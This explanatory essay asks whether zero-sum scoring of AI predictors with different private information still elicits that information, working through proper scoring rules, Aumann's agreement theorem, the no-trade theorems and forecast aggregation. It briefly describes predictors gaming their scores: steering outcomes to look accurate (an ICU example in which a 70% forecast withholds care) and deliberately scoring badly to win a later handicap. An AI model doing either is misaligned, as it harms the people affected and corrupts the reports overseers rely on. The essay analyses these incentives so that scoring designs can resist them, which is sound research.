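# Can zero-sum scoring of differently informed AI predictors still bring out their private information?

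## What is zero-sum scoring, and why might it silence a predictor that knows more?

Zero-sum scoring grades probability forecasts against one another. Each forecaster's result is its accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals, so the group's results add up to zero. Researchers in decision analysis devised the method for panels of human experts, and at least one large forecasting website uses a version of it. Some AI safety researchers propose using it to train predictive AI systems.

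The proofs behind the AI proposal assume that the competing systems all have the same information. An argument from economics suggests that zero-sum scoring may fail when they don't. Rational people who start from the same beliefs should not bet against each other merely because each has private evidence, and a zero-sum score resembles a bet. If the argument carries over, a system that knows something its rivals don't would keep it to itself, and whoever asked for the forecast would learn nothing new.

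### A forecast with the evidence split in two

A harbour master asks two AI systems, A and B, whether a cargo ship will dock by Friday. The harbour master is the principal, the party that asks for predictions and may act on them, and A and B are the predictors. Before seeing any evidence specific to this voyage, both put the chance at 50%, which is their common prior. A then reads weather data for the route and B reads the ship's engine log, so each has a private signal, meaning evidence that the other lacks. Suppose the weather data indicate the right outcome 80% of the time and the engine log 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and today both indicate that the ship will dock by Friday.

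A posterior is a probability revised using evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its value. A predictor multiplies its prior odds that the ship will be on time by the chance of seeing the evidence if the ship will be on time, divided by the chance of seeing it if the ship will be late. For A this ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, a posterior of 80%. For B it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which gives a posterior of 60%. Someone who held both signals would multiply by both ratios and get odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%. The harbour master would like to have this combined estimate, but neither predictor can reach it alone.

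Each predictor also knows a lot about the other. B knows that A has weather data and how reliable such data are, but not what they indicate today. The economists' arguments require this to be common knowledge, which means that A knows that B knows it, B knows that A knows it, and so on without end. This matters because a predictor that suspects its rival of careless reasoning, or thinks that its rival suspects it, may see a chance to gain where a predictor without such doubts would see none.

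### Scoring a single predictor

The harbour master needs to give A a reason to say 80% and not some other number. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The obvious rule, which sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus shows this with a fair die. A forecaster who honestly gives a six a 17% chance averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80.

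Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximises the expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) mentions that the platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic, or log, score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score rests on squared error. Some writers treat it as a penalty to minimise, but with the sign turned so that higher is better, a report $q$ earns

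$$s(q,x) = 1-(x-q)^2,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a predictor with posterior $p$, the expected score works out at

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is the price of misreporting, and it vanishes only at $q = p$. Here is what A, with its posterior of 80%, can expect from various reports:

| A's report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
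| 60% | 0.800 | −0.592 |
| 70% | 0.830 | −0.526 |
| 80% | 0.840 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.830 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.804 | −0.929 |

Honest forecasts score better in both columns. The log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets minus infinity, so Metaculus keeps forecasts on yes-or-no questions between 0.1% and 99.9%.

### Scoring predictors against each other

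The competitive version goes back to Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who centred each forecaster's payment on the average payment to everyone else. With $n$ predictors and a strictly proper score $s$, predictor $i$ receives

$$S_i = s(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_j),$$

where $p_i$ is now predictor $i$'s report. Every $s(p_i)$ enters the grand total once with a plus sign and $n-1$ times with a weight of $-1/(n-1)$, so the total is zero whatever happens. As long as a predictor's report cannot influence the reports of its rivals, the amount subtracted is out of its hands, and the report that maximises $s(p_i)$ also maximises $S_i$.

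Suppose A reports 80% and B reports 60% under the Brier score. If the ship docks on time, A's own score is 0.96 and B's is 0.84, so A ends with +0.12 and B with −0.12. If the ship is late, their own scores are 0.36 and 0.64, so A ends with −0.28 and B with +0.28. Suppose also that each sees the other's number and learns nothing from it. A, still at 80%, expects 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = +0.04. B, still at 60%, expects −0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.28, which is also +0.04.

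So both predictors expect to gain, but they cannot both be right because their winnings sum to zero. An observer with both signals would put the probability at 86%, at which A gains about 0.06 on average and B loses as much. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) describes beliefs that don't change in response to the other side's confidence as immutable, and presents a zero-sum betting scheme for people who hold them. The worry about silence arises because a rational B would instead ask why A is so confident.

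AI predictors already compete under zero-sum scoring. Metaculus' Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100, so the Peer scores on any question sum to zero. In a tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus ranked 173 AI bots on 297 questions by their summed Peer scores. Ten professional human forecasters answered a third of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

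A contest for rank, unlike a zero-sum score, can reward exaggeration. In *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score, and find that they should typically push their reports towards zero or one. Suppose A believes the ship has an 80% chance of arriving on time, its rival has said 85%, and only finishing first counts. An honest report of 80% wins only if the ship is late, one time in five, whereas a report of 90% wins four times in five. The zero-sum score does not reward this because it depends on the margin, and exaggerating lowers the margin A can expect. Prizes can restore the incentive to exaggerate. Metaculus squares a forecaster's summed Peer scores before dividing up a tournament's prize pool and pays nothing for a negative sum, so the money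 is not zero-sum even where the scores are. It considers the arrangement essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

### Why anyone would score AI systems this way

The case for zero-sum scoring in AI safety rests on the danger that a prediction changes what it predicts. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. A prediction of 90% would trigger the care and make the prediction badly wrong. The predictor scores best by saying exactly 70%, which withholds the care and leaves most of these patients to die. Even an honest predictor expects a Brier score of only $1-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the event. That is 0.75 for a coin toss and 0.91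 for an event with a 90% chance, so a lone predictor with any influence over events gains by making them less uncertain. If it is instead scored on the difference between its score and that of an equally well-informed rival, moving an event's probability from 50% to 90% raises both scores by 0.16 and leaves the difference at zero. Hudson uses this cancellation to prove a theorem about predictions conditional on what the principal does, but the theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves predictors with different information to future work.

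### The worry, step by step

Human forecasters face a mild form of the problem. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that competition over relative rank is zero-sum, so a competitor does better to keep new evidence private than to publish it. That competitor still uses the evidence to make forecasts. The argument from economics goes further and concludes that the evidence would not give the competitor a reason to enter the contest.

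Suppose B is back at 60% and A offers to stake score on the ship being on time, at odds that look attractive to someone at 60%. B knows that A has weather data and doesn't bet for fun. The offer is therefore evidence that the weather is good, and once B takes that into account, the odds no longer look attractive. A can reason the same way about anyone who would accept. The no-trade theorems make this reasoning exact. Galanis's *No trade under verifiable information* describes them as results about when agents "cannot agree to disagree" on what a security is worth.

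1. A zero-sum score is a bet. A predictor whose report differs from its rival's has staked score on the difference, and can win only what the rival loses. This needs a closed pot, with no money or score coming in from the principal and no third party who is content to lose.
2. Rational predictors refuse bets that rest on private information alone, because a rival's willingness to bet is itself bad news. This needs a common prior and common knowledge that everyone is rational. It also takes for granted that a predictor is free to refuse.
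3. A predictor that refuses the bet does not act on its signal. It stays silent, or it repeats the 50% that everyone knew already. Those two ways out are equally safe only if repeating the prior really does avoid the bet, which is doubtful when the rival reports something else.
4. So the private information stays hidden, and the principal ends up with the common prior. This supposes that information can reach the principal only through bets that somebody is willing to make.

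*Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) sought a betting scheme that people would join willingly and that needed no outside money. The no-trade theorem was an obstacle, so the paper assumed that real participants break at least one of the theorem's conditions. People do trade in zero-sum markets, and even in negative-sum ones, because their priors differ, because they are overconfident or reason imperfectly, or because some of the people around them trade for other reasons. The assumption is reasonable for people but less safe for AI systems, which may reason far better than people do and may share much of their training, and hence something close to a common prior.

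### Honesty, disclosure and aggregation

The phrase "stays hidden" in the conclusion covers several different failures, and a scoring system can suffer from one without the others.

A report is honest when it equals the predictor's posterior. If A says 50% after seeing good weather, A has misreported. If A says nothing, A hasn't lied, but the harbour master is no better off. A strictly proper scoring rule directly addresses only honesty, not whether A reports or whether the harbour master benefits.

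A report discloses a predictor's signal if other people can work out the signal from it. When A says 80%, for example, anyone who knows the set-up can tell that the weather data were favourable. A dishonest report can also disclose the signal. If A always says 95% when the data are favourable and 5% when they aren't, and everybody knows this, they can still infer what A saw. But an honest report may disclose nothing. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) describes two players who each toss a coin and see only their own toss, and a security worth 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. Each player's honest probability of a match is 50%, whichever way their own coin fell. Together the players know whether the coins match, but the principal learns nothing about it from their honest reports.

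Aggregation means finding the probability that all the signals together support, which for the ship is 86%. Even if the predictors' reports of 80% and 60% are honest and fully revealing, the harbour master still has to combine them. The 2014 paper by Lambert and colleagues describes plain averaging as robust and practical, and for a crowd of forecasters it often is. Here it gives 70%, less than A's report alone, because B's mildly good news lowers the average when it should raise the estimate. Multiplying the odds gives the right 86%, but the harbour master has to know that both predictors started at 50% and that their errors are unrelated. If B had worked from a blurred copy of A's weather data instead of the engine log, B could have honestly reported the same 60%, and the right answer would have been 80%.

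## What do the agreement and no-trade theorems prove?

The argument that rational predictors refuse to bet on private information goes back to Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on different evidence. He called the result mathematically trivial once the right framework is in place, and the no-trade theorems reuse that framework.

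### Aumann's agreement theorem

A state is a full description of one way the world could be, including what each person has seen. The common prior gives each state a probability. A private signal sorts the states into groups, and its holder learns only which group contains the true state. The ship example has eight states (ship on time or late, weather data good or bad, engine log good or bad). A's two groups are the four states with good weather data and the four with bad weather data.

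Start from the true state and add every state that A cannot rule out. Then add every state that B could not rule out if any of those were the true state, and keep alternating between A and B in this way until no new states are added. Call the resulting set $P$. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state of $P$.

Suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior for an event $E$ is $q_A$ and that B's is $q_B$. By construction $P$ consists of whole groups of A's, say $P_1, P_2, \dots$, and in each of them $E$ takes up a share $q_A$ of the prior probability. Adding up gives

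$$\Pr(E\cap P)=\sum_k \Pr(E\cap P_k)=q_A\sum_k \Pr(P_k)=q_A\Pr(P).$$

But $P$ also consists of whole groups of B's, so the same sum gives $\Pr(E\cap P)=q_B\Pr(P)$, and therefore $q_A=q_B$. This argument needs the common prior. If A and B weighted the states differently, the two sums would use different versions of $\Pr$, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ could differ.

Common knowledge is essential too. Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Four states, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, are equally likely, and the event is "$w$ or $z$". The first person learns whether the state is in $\{w,x\}$ or $\{y,z\}$, and the second learns only whether it is $z$. If the true state is $w$, the first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's without being told. But the second person cannot rule out $y$, and in $y$ the first person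 could not rule out $z$, where the second would be certain of the event. The second person therefore isn't sure that the first knows about the 1/3, so the posteriors are not common knowledge and the two can still disagree.

The theorem's assumption of a common prior comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. But they might disagree because they suspect each other of systematic bias.

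### Talking until they agree

Aumann's theorem applies once two people's posteriors are common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how they can reach that point by taking turns announcing their current posteriors. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced something else. If each person's signal can take only finitely many values, the discarding must eventually stop. From then on, both people can predict every announcement, so their posteriors are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

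In the ship example, this takes two announcements. A announces 80%. From this, B infers that the weather data are good, multiplies the odds and announces 86%. B would have announced 73% if the engine log had been bad, so A infers that the log is good and also moves to 86%.

Other conversations look much less like learning. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs one in which the two sides agree on 25% for several turns and then jump to 75%. Here is a short version, scaled up to 80 equally likely cases, in which A learns the row and B learns the column.

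| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 9 on time, 3 late | none | 24 late |
| Middle row | none | 3 on time | 9 late |
| Bottom row | 24 late | 8 on time | none |

Suppose the true case is in the top left cell. A says 25%, which reveals nothing, because every row gives 25%. B also says 25%. They seem to agree, but A now knows that B saw the left column, since either of the other columns would have made B certain. The ship is on time in 9 of the 12 cases in the top left cell, so A now says 75%, and B then says the same. With more rows and columns, the apparent agreement can last arbitrarily long.

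The 1982 paper uses the same trick to construct an example in which two people repeat conflicting numbers round after round and then suddenly agree. The 2023 paper proves that any finite sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation. So a principal who sees only the numbers, and doesn't know what evidence each predictor might have had, can't tell whether the predictors are reasoning well or whether more information is about to come out.

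### Agreement can leave the question open

Predictors can also agree without aggregating their information. Ostrovsky's two coin-tossers, for example, are asked whether their fair coins match. Each announces a probability of 1/2 however their own coin landed, so neither can rule anything out from the other's announcement, no matter how often they repeat it. Their posteriors are equal and common knowledge, as in Aumann's theorem, but if either player revealed how their coin landed, the other would know the answer.

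Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe such cases as rare. They show that, with probability 1, a single step of the process brings both people to the posterior they would have reached by pooling their evidence. The coin game is an exception because it depends on an exact tie, which a slight bias in the coins would break. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with slightly loaded dice, and the same holds for coins. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, a player who sees heads says 51% and a player who sees tails says 49%, so the stated probability reveals the toss.

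That is only partly reassuring. If the players round to the nearest 5%, both numbers become 50% and nobody learns anything. Some ties also come from the structure of the situation rather than from luck. In another example from the review, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time, and someone flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each would put the probability that the coin favours heads at 90%. When one of them says so, the other moves to about 94%, and the conversation ends there. If they had compared the flips they saw, they would have moved to 99% if the flips were different and stayed at 90% if they were the same. A posterior reflects how strong someone's evidence is but not where it came from, and AI predictors that draw on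 overlapping data could easily be in this position.

### From agreement to bets

A similar argument applies to bets. Suppose a bet pays A an amount $X$ that depends on the state, B receives $-X$, and it is common knowledge that both accept. Let $P$ be the set built as before. A accepts in each of its groups inside $P$, so the mean of $X$ in each group is at least zero, and so is the mean over all of $P$. B also accepts in each of its groups, so the mean of $-X$ in each is at least zero, and the mean of $X$ over $P$ is at most zero. The mean over $P$ is therefore zero. Numbers that are all at least zero can average zero only if each of them is zero, so A expects to gain nothing whatever its signal, and the same is true of B.

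In the ship example, A and B each expected to gain 0.04. Rational predictors can both expect a gain temporarily, but not once it is common knowledge that they do. The proof uses the common prior (both averages over $P$ have the same weights) and the cancellation of payments. It also implicitly relies on the freedom to refuse, because "at least zero" holds only if a player who expects a loss can decline the bet and get zero.

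*On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole, 1982) works out the market version and credits the basic result to the economist David Kreps. Tirole's traders share a prior, are risk-averse or risk-neutral, and infer whatever they can from the price. The market is purely speculative, meaning that the gains sum to zero and no trader's existing position is correlated with the return on the asset. Under these conditions, risk-averse traders do not trade, and risk-neutral traders may trade but expect no gain from it.

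The allowance for risk-neutral traders matters for scoring because a predictor that maximises its expected score is, by definition, risk-neutral about score. Tirole's result implies only that such a predictor is indifferent between staying out and taking a bet worth nothing on average, not that it will stay out.

Tirole gives the example of a seminar speaker who states a doubtful proposition. Audience members who know nothing about it won't bet against the speaker, who has been working on the topic, but anyone with a counterexample will. The speaker can work out that only people with counterexamples would take the bet, and therefore won't bet.

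Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove a theorem that covers any voluntary trading procedure and does not need a full common prior. In their opening example, a grain trader gets a private report on the crop halfway through the season. Traders may start with different probabilities for a good harvest, as long as they agree on how likely each possible report would be if the harvest were good and how likely if it were bad. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs concordant. They also assume that the traders are at least weakly risk-averse, and that before the private information arrives they have already made every trade that could make someone better off without making anyone worse off (a Pareto-optimal position). If it is then common knowledge that a trade is feasible and that everyone likes it at least as much as not trading, everyone is indifferent between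 trading and not trading. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, the only such trade is no trade.

The proof is by contradiction. If somebody strictly gained from such a trade, the traders could have signed a contract in advance to trade whenever the set $P$ came up and do nothing otherwise. That contract would have improved on the starting position, which contradicts the premise that no improvement was possible. According to a footnote, Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who would not join any club that would have him as a member.

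In Milgrom and Stokey's setting, different priors do not lead to further trade because the traders have already traded on them. Two AI predictors that meet once, over a single question, have had no earlier round of trading, so a difference in their priors would still give them a reason to bet.

### A bet that unravels

An example shows how the refusals spread. A bet has four equally likely states, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount in the second column (a minus sign means player 1 pays). The expected gains are what each player would calculate from its own signal, without thinking about the other player.

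| State | Paid to player 1 | Player 1 learns | Player 1 expects | Player 2 learns | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +32 | a or b | +2 | a | −32 |
| b | −28 | a or b | +2 | b or c | +4 |
| c | +20 | c or d | +2 | b or c | +4 |
| d | −16 | c or d | +2 | d | +16 |

At first sight both players want to bet in every state but a. Now let them think about each other.

1. Player 2 refuses in state a, where it would lose 32 for certain.
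2. Player 1, on learning "a or b", realises that the bet can only go ahead in b, where player 1 loses 28. It refuses.
3. Player 2, on learning "b or c", realises that player 1 refuses in b. The bet can only go ahead in c, where player 2 loses 20. It refuses.
4. Player 1, on learning "c or d", realises that the bet can only go ahead in d, where player 1 loses 16. It refuses.

Player 2 would still gladly bet in state d, but there is nobody left to bet with.

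The bet looks safest in state c, where player 1 expects to gain 2, player 2 expects to gain 4, and each can work out that the other would at first accept. But this initial willingness to accept is not common knowledge. In c, player 2 cannot rule out b; in b, player 1 could not rule out a; and in a, player 2 refuses. That refusal leads player 1 to refuse in b, which in turn leads player 2 to refuse in c.

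Whether a player accepts the bet depends on how far they follow the chain. Milgrom and Stokey have a similar example with five possible signals. Naive players accept because their own signal favours the bet. Slightly more sophisticated players ask whether the other side would accept, conclude that they would learn nothing from its acceptance, and accept as well. Players with fully rational expectations refuse at every signal except one, where the bet is exactly even, and a little risk aversion makes them refuse there too. People often stop early in the chain. Palfrey (2007) and a co-author ran a laboratory bargaining game in which a no-trade theorem applied, and players still traded between 16% and 32% of the time.

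The players could also discuss the bet before committing to it. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) shows that when two parties share a prior and know how each other's information is structured, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough that at least one of them will refuse it. Suppose the state is c again, and each player says in turn whether it would still accept, given what it has heard. Player 2 says yes, which rules out a. Player 1 says yes, which rules out b, because if player 1 had learned "a or b", it would now know that the state was b and that it would lose. Player 2 now knows that the state is c and says no. Player 1 then knows it too, since in d player 2 would have said yes again. In the other three states, the discussion also reveals the state and leads one player to refuse.

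Nobody bets in either case, but a bystander learns the exact state if the players answer candidly and nothing if they work through the refusals silently. Both outcomes are consistent with the no-trade theorem.

### Revealing prices without trade

Milgrom and Stokey's second theorem makes a similar point about markets. Traders first trade before anyone has private information. Let $q(\theta)$ be the price at that stage of a claim that pays out if outcome $\theta$ happens. The private signals then arrive, and the market reopens. Writing $z$ for all the signals taken together, the new prices

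$$\hat q(\theta)=q(\theta)\,\Pr(z\mid\theta)$$

are an equilibrium. At these prices everyone is content to keep what they already hold. But anyone who compares the new prices with the old ones can read off $\Pr(z\mid\theta)$ and apply Bayes' rule as if they had seen every signal. This is called a fully revealing equilibrium.

Suppose that claims on "on time" and "late" both cost 0.50 before A and B look at their data. The probability of good weather data and a good engine log is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the ship will be on time, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 if it will be late. Multiplying these by the old prices gives new prices of 0.24 and 0.04. Only their ratio matters, and this ratio of 6 to 1 gives the 86% that the harbour master wanted, although nobody has traded or made a profit.

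Other equilibria may reveal less. Milgrom and Stokey's third theorem covers those too, for strictly risk-averse traders with smooth preferences. It shows that in any equilibrium, a trader who has seen how prices changed would reach the same posterior without its own signal.

So the no-trade theorem limits trade and profit, but it doesn't imply that the information stays hidden, and that last step of the worry about zero-sum scoring needs its own argument. The second theorem shows that revealing prices would be stable once they were in place, but not how they would arise, so it doesn't establish that the information will come out. Milgrom and Stokey raise this problem in their conclusion, asking how information comes to be reflected in prices if informed traders do not trade, and why anyone would pay to gather it. Galanis is more pessimistic about markets with a known insider, where the price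 may stay some way from the true value if nobody dares to trade. In a scoring contest, reports take the place of prices, so much depends on who reports, when they report, and who sees the reports.

### What lets trade back in

If any assumption in the proof fails, the conclusion may not hold. Tirole lists the first four cases below, and the last two come from the argument above.

| What changes | Why the proof fails |
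|---|---|
| Some traders enjoy risk | They may accept a bet that they expect to lose |
| Traders have different priors | The two averages use different weights, and both sides can expect a gain |
| Some traders are irrational, or buy and sell regardless of the price | They accept expected losses, and the others share the proceeds |
| Some traders want insurance | They willingly pay, on average, to shed a risk they already carry |
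| Acceptance is not common knowledge | The chain of refusals may never start, or may stop short |
| An outsider adds money | The payments no longer cancel |

The agreement and no-trade theorems can hold even when agents reason imperfectly. In a 1989 paper, Geanakoplos worked out which mistakes in processing information are compatible with the theorems. Agents must never rule out the truth, and their mistakes must meet some further conditions. The agreement theorem holds under the widest range of mistakes. The range is narrowest for the claim that nobody speculates in equilibrium, but even this claim does not require perfect reasoning.

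Even when trade becomes possible again, it may not reveal private information. Galanis gives the two coin-tossers different priors. Before looking, one puts the chance of a match at one third and the other puts it at two thirds. Each coin is still uninformative on its own, so neither player changes its mind after looking. Both opinions are common knowledge and both players are happy to bet, but the bet reveals nothing about either coin. In the four-state game, by contrast, the players could disclose everything without betting.

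Galanis mainly asks what kind of private information would prevent trade whatever the traders' priors. In the simplest case, everyone knows that one trader always knows what the security is worth. Nobody else will accept that trader's offers, because anyone who disagreed with the trader would have to be wrong. Galanis shows that a weaker condition is enough. Some trader would have to know, in one of the states still possible, that the value is above some threshold and, in another, that it is below that threshold. An oil expert whose tests sometimes show that a well is worth more than a certain sum, and sometimes that it is worth less, meets this condition even if the tests are often inconclusive. Such a trader's valuation must differ between the two states under any prior, so it cannot be common knowledge. Conversely, if no trader meets the condition and the security pays a different amount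 in every state, there are always priors under which the traders' valuations are common knowledge but unequal.

In this theorem, "no trade" means only that traders' exact valuations cannot be common knowledge if they are unequal, and a bet requires less than that. Suppose a security is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, and one trader learns whether the value is in the lower or the upper pair, which satisfies Galanis's condition. If that trader's prior makes 2 much more likely than 1, and the other trader learns nothing but is almost sure the value is 1, then it is common knowledge that the first trader values the security at more than 1.50 and the second at less. Both would gladly trade at 1.50. So when priors differ, traders can still bet even if one of them has partial inside information.

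The condition can also hold at the start of a conversation and fail later. Galanis adds a fifth state to the coin game, with a payoff of 5, which one of the traders would recognise. When that trader announces a lower valuation, everyone rules out the fifth state, which returns the two to the coin game with different priors, where they disagree permanently. To guarantee agreement, the condition must hold after the announcements have stopped changing anyone's mind. By then it can hold only if everyone already knows what the security is worth, so requiring it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

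## Does the no-trade argument apply to predictors that cannot refuse to be scored?

The no-trade argument does not apply to these predictors, as long as they report under seal and cannot influence the outcome. The no-trade proofs rely on each side's freedom to turn down a bet, and an AI system in training usually lacks that freedom. The developer asks a question, takes whatever the system outputs and scores it. A predictor that cannot refuse may expect to lose and still have no better option than to report its true posterior.

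### Why honesty is the best report

Suppose two equally good predictors forecast an event with a prior probability of 50%. Each gets one signal, "yes" or "no", which is right with probability 0.8, and the two signals' errors are independent given the outcome. A predictor's posterior is 80% after seeing "yes" and 20% after seeing "no".

Let $X$ be the outcome, $q$ the report that predictor $i$ is considering, and $R_j$ the report of rival $j$, which $i$ does not know. Given its signal, $i$ expects

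$$E[S_i\mid\text{signal}]=E[s(q,X)\mid\text{signal}]-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}E[s(R_j,X)\mid\text{signal}].$$

Because the reports are sealed, $q$ cannot change any $R_j$, and it does not affect the outcome either. The subtracted term is therefore the same for every $q$, so the best report is the one that maximises the first term. Since $s$ is strictly proper, only the true posterior does that. Honesty therefore beats every other report whatever the rivals do, which makes it a strictly dominant strategy.

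Here is what a predictor that has seen "yes" expects from a zero-sum Brier score against three different rivals:

| Its report | Rival always says 50% | Rival has an equally good signal and is honest | Rival knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| 80% | +0.09 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 94% | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

A better rival lowers every entry in the column, but the entry for 80% is still the best. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a lottery whose odds follow the zero-sum score. The proof covers a predictor that believes its rival already knows the answer, whereas earlier work on competitive scoring had treated the rivals' reports as fixed numbers.

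The no-trade argument does not apply to predictors that cannot refuse to be scored. A bettor has to consider how likely the event is in only the cases where the other side accepts the bet. Compulsory scoring compares the reports in every case, so predictors have no such selection to correct for.

A predictor cannot avoid the bet by repeating the prior. If it reports 50% against an honest rival, it loses 0.09 on average. If both predictors report 50%, both score zero, but either could gain 0.09 on average by switching to its posterior, so something other than the scores would have to keep them both at 50%. Each predictor needs only its own posterior to find its best report, so the proof does not require a common prior or common knowledge of rationality.

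The same proof shows that subtracting rivals' scores does not make predictors more honest in this setting, since plain scoring gives the same incentive. Hudson saw this in one version of a toy experiment, which trained a model against a frozen copy of itself so that only the model's own score shaped each update. The updates were nearly identical to those from ordinary training in which predictions could not affect outcomes. The subtraction becomes useful when predictions can affect outcomes.

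### What to do with two reports of 80%

Suppose both predictors see "yes". Each honestly reports 80%, which reveals its signal. Together the two signals support odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17 or about 94%. Neither predictor reports 94%, because neither has enough evidence to believe it, and guessing it would lower the predictor's expected score, as the last row of the table shows. The principal therefore has to combine the two reports to reach 94%.

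If the reports are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the prior is $\pi$ and the errors are independent given the outcome, the combined probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The last factor corrects for counting the prior twice, since both reports already include it. With a prior of 50%, the factor is 1. With a prior of 20%, two reports of 80% support odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%. With a prior of 80%, the same two reports mean that neither predictor has learned anything, so the combined probability is still 80%. As in the ship example, the principal also needs to know whether the signals overlap, and honest reports on a single question don't reveal the prior or the overlap.

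Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, work out how well a principal who sees only two honest reports can do without this knowledge. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra mean squared error compared with someone who knows the whole set-up and sees both signals. For scale, always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25.

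| How the two signals are related | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| One is more informative than the other in every respect | 0.0225 |
| Errors are independent given the outcome | between 0.0225 and 0.0226 |
| Errors are independent given a hidden condition that only makes the outcome more or less likely | between 0.0234 and 0.0255 |
| Any relation at all | 0.25 |

The third row fits many real forecasts. Weather data and an engine log may both bear on whether a ship's voyage is going well, but a ship whose voyage is going well can still be late. If such ships arrive on time 85% of the time, the estimate should not exceed 85%, however strongly the two predictors agree. For independent errors, the paper's rule is a simple weighted sum of the reports' log-odds, and its worst-case loss is about a tenth of the error from always predicting 50%.

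In the last row no rule beats a constant 50%. The two coin-tossers show why, since both honestly say 50% whatever they have seen.

A record of each predictor's past forecasts helps in some of these cases. An honest predictor's forecasts average out to the prior. If the errors are independent given the outcome, the prior is the only number missing from the formula, so regret falls to zero. Regret also falls to zero when one signal is more informative in every respect, because the principal can tell from the records which predictor to follow. If any relationship between the signals is possible, separate records don't improve the worst case. A joint record of how often the event happened after each pair of reports would often help in practice, but not with the coin-tossers, whose reports never vary.

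### Predictors that can walk away

Now let the predictors decline. Suppose that one has a signal that is right 90% of the time and the other has one that is right 70% of the time, and the principal uses the log score with logarithms to base 2, so that scores come in bits. An honest predictor with accuracy $a$ expects

$$a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2(1-a),$$

which is −0.47 bits for the stronger predictor and −0.88 for the weaker. In a zero-sum contest the weaker one therefore loses about 0.41 bits a question, whichever way its signal points. It would leave, and the stronger predictor would have nobody to compete against.

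Adding more predictors only delays this. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, three predictors expect +0.33, −0.05 and −0.29 bits. If the weakest leaves, the middle one faces only the strongest and expects −0.25 bits, so it leaves too. Unless all the predictors are equally good, at least one expects to lose. Equally good predictors expect exactly zero, so they would leave if taking part required any effort or expense. So the no-trade argument does apply to the decision to enter.

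Adding a constant to the weaker predictor's score solves the problem. If the principal adds 0.42 bits regardless of the predictor's report or the outcome, that predictor expects a small gain from taking part. A constant does not change which report is best, so honesty remains dominant. Kilgour and Gerchak allowed for fixed subsidies to each forecaster in the original competitive scoring rule, and Hudson's general formula for a zero-sum score also includes a constant, although most of the theorems set it to zero for simplicity. With the constant, the scores add up to a fixed total instead of zero, and the terms comparing the predictors still cancel exactly.

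The principal doesn't even have to supply the extra score. It could handicap the predictors by adding 0.41 bits to the weaker one's score and subtracting 0.41 bits from the stronger one's, and both would then expect zero. But the principal would have to know their accuracies in advance. If it estimated them from past scores, a predictor could do badly on purpose to get a better handicap later, and honest reporting on the current question would no longer be a dominant strategy.

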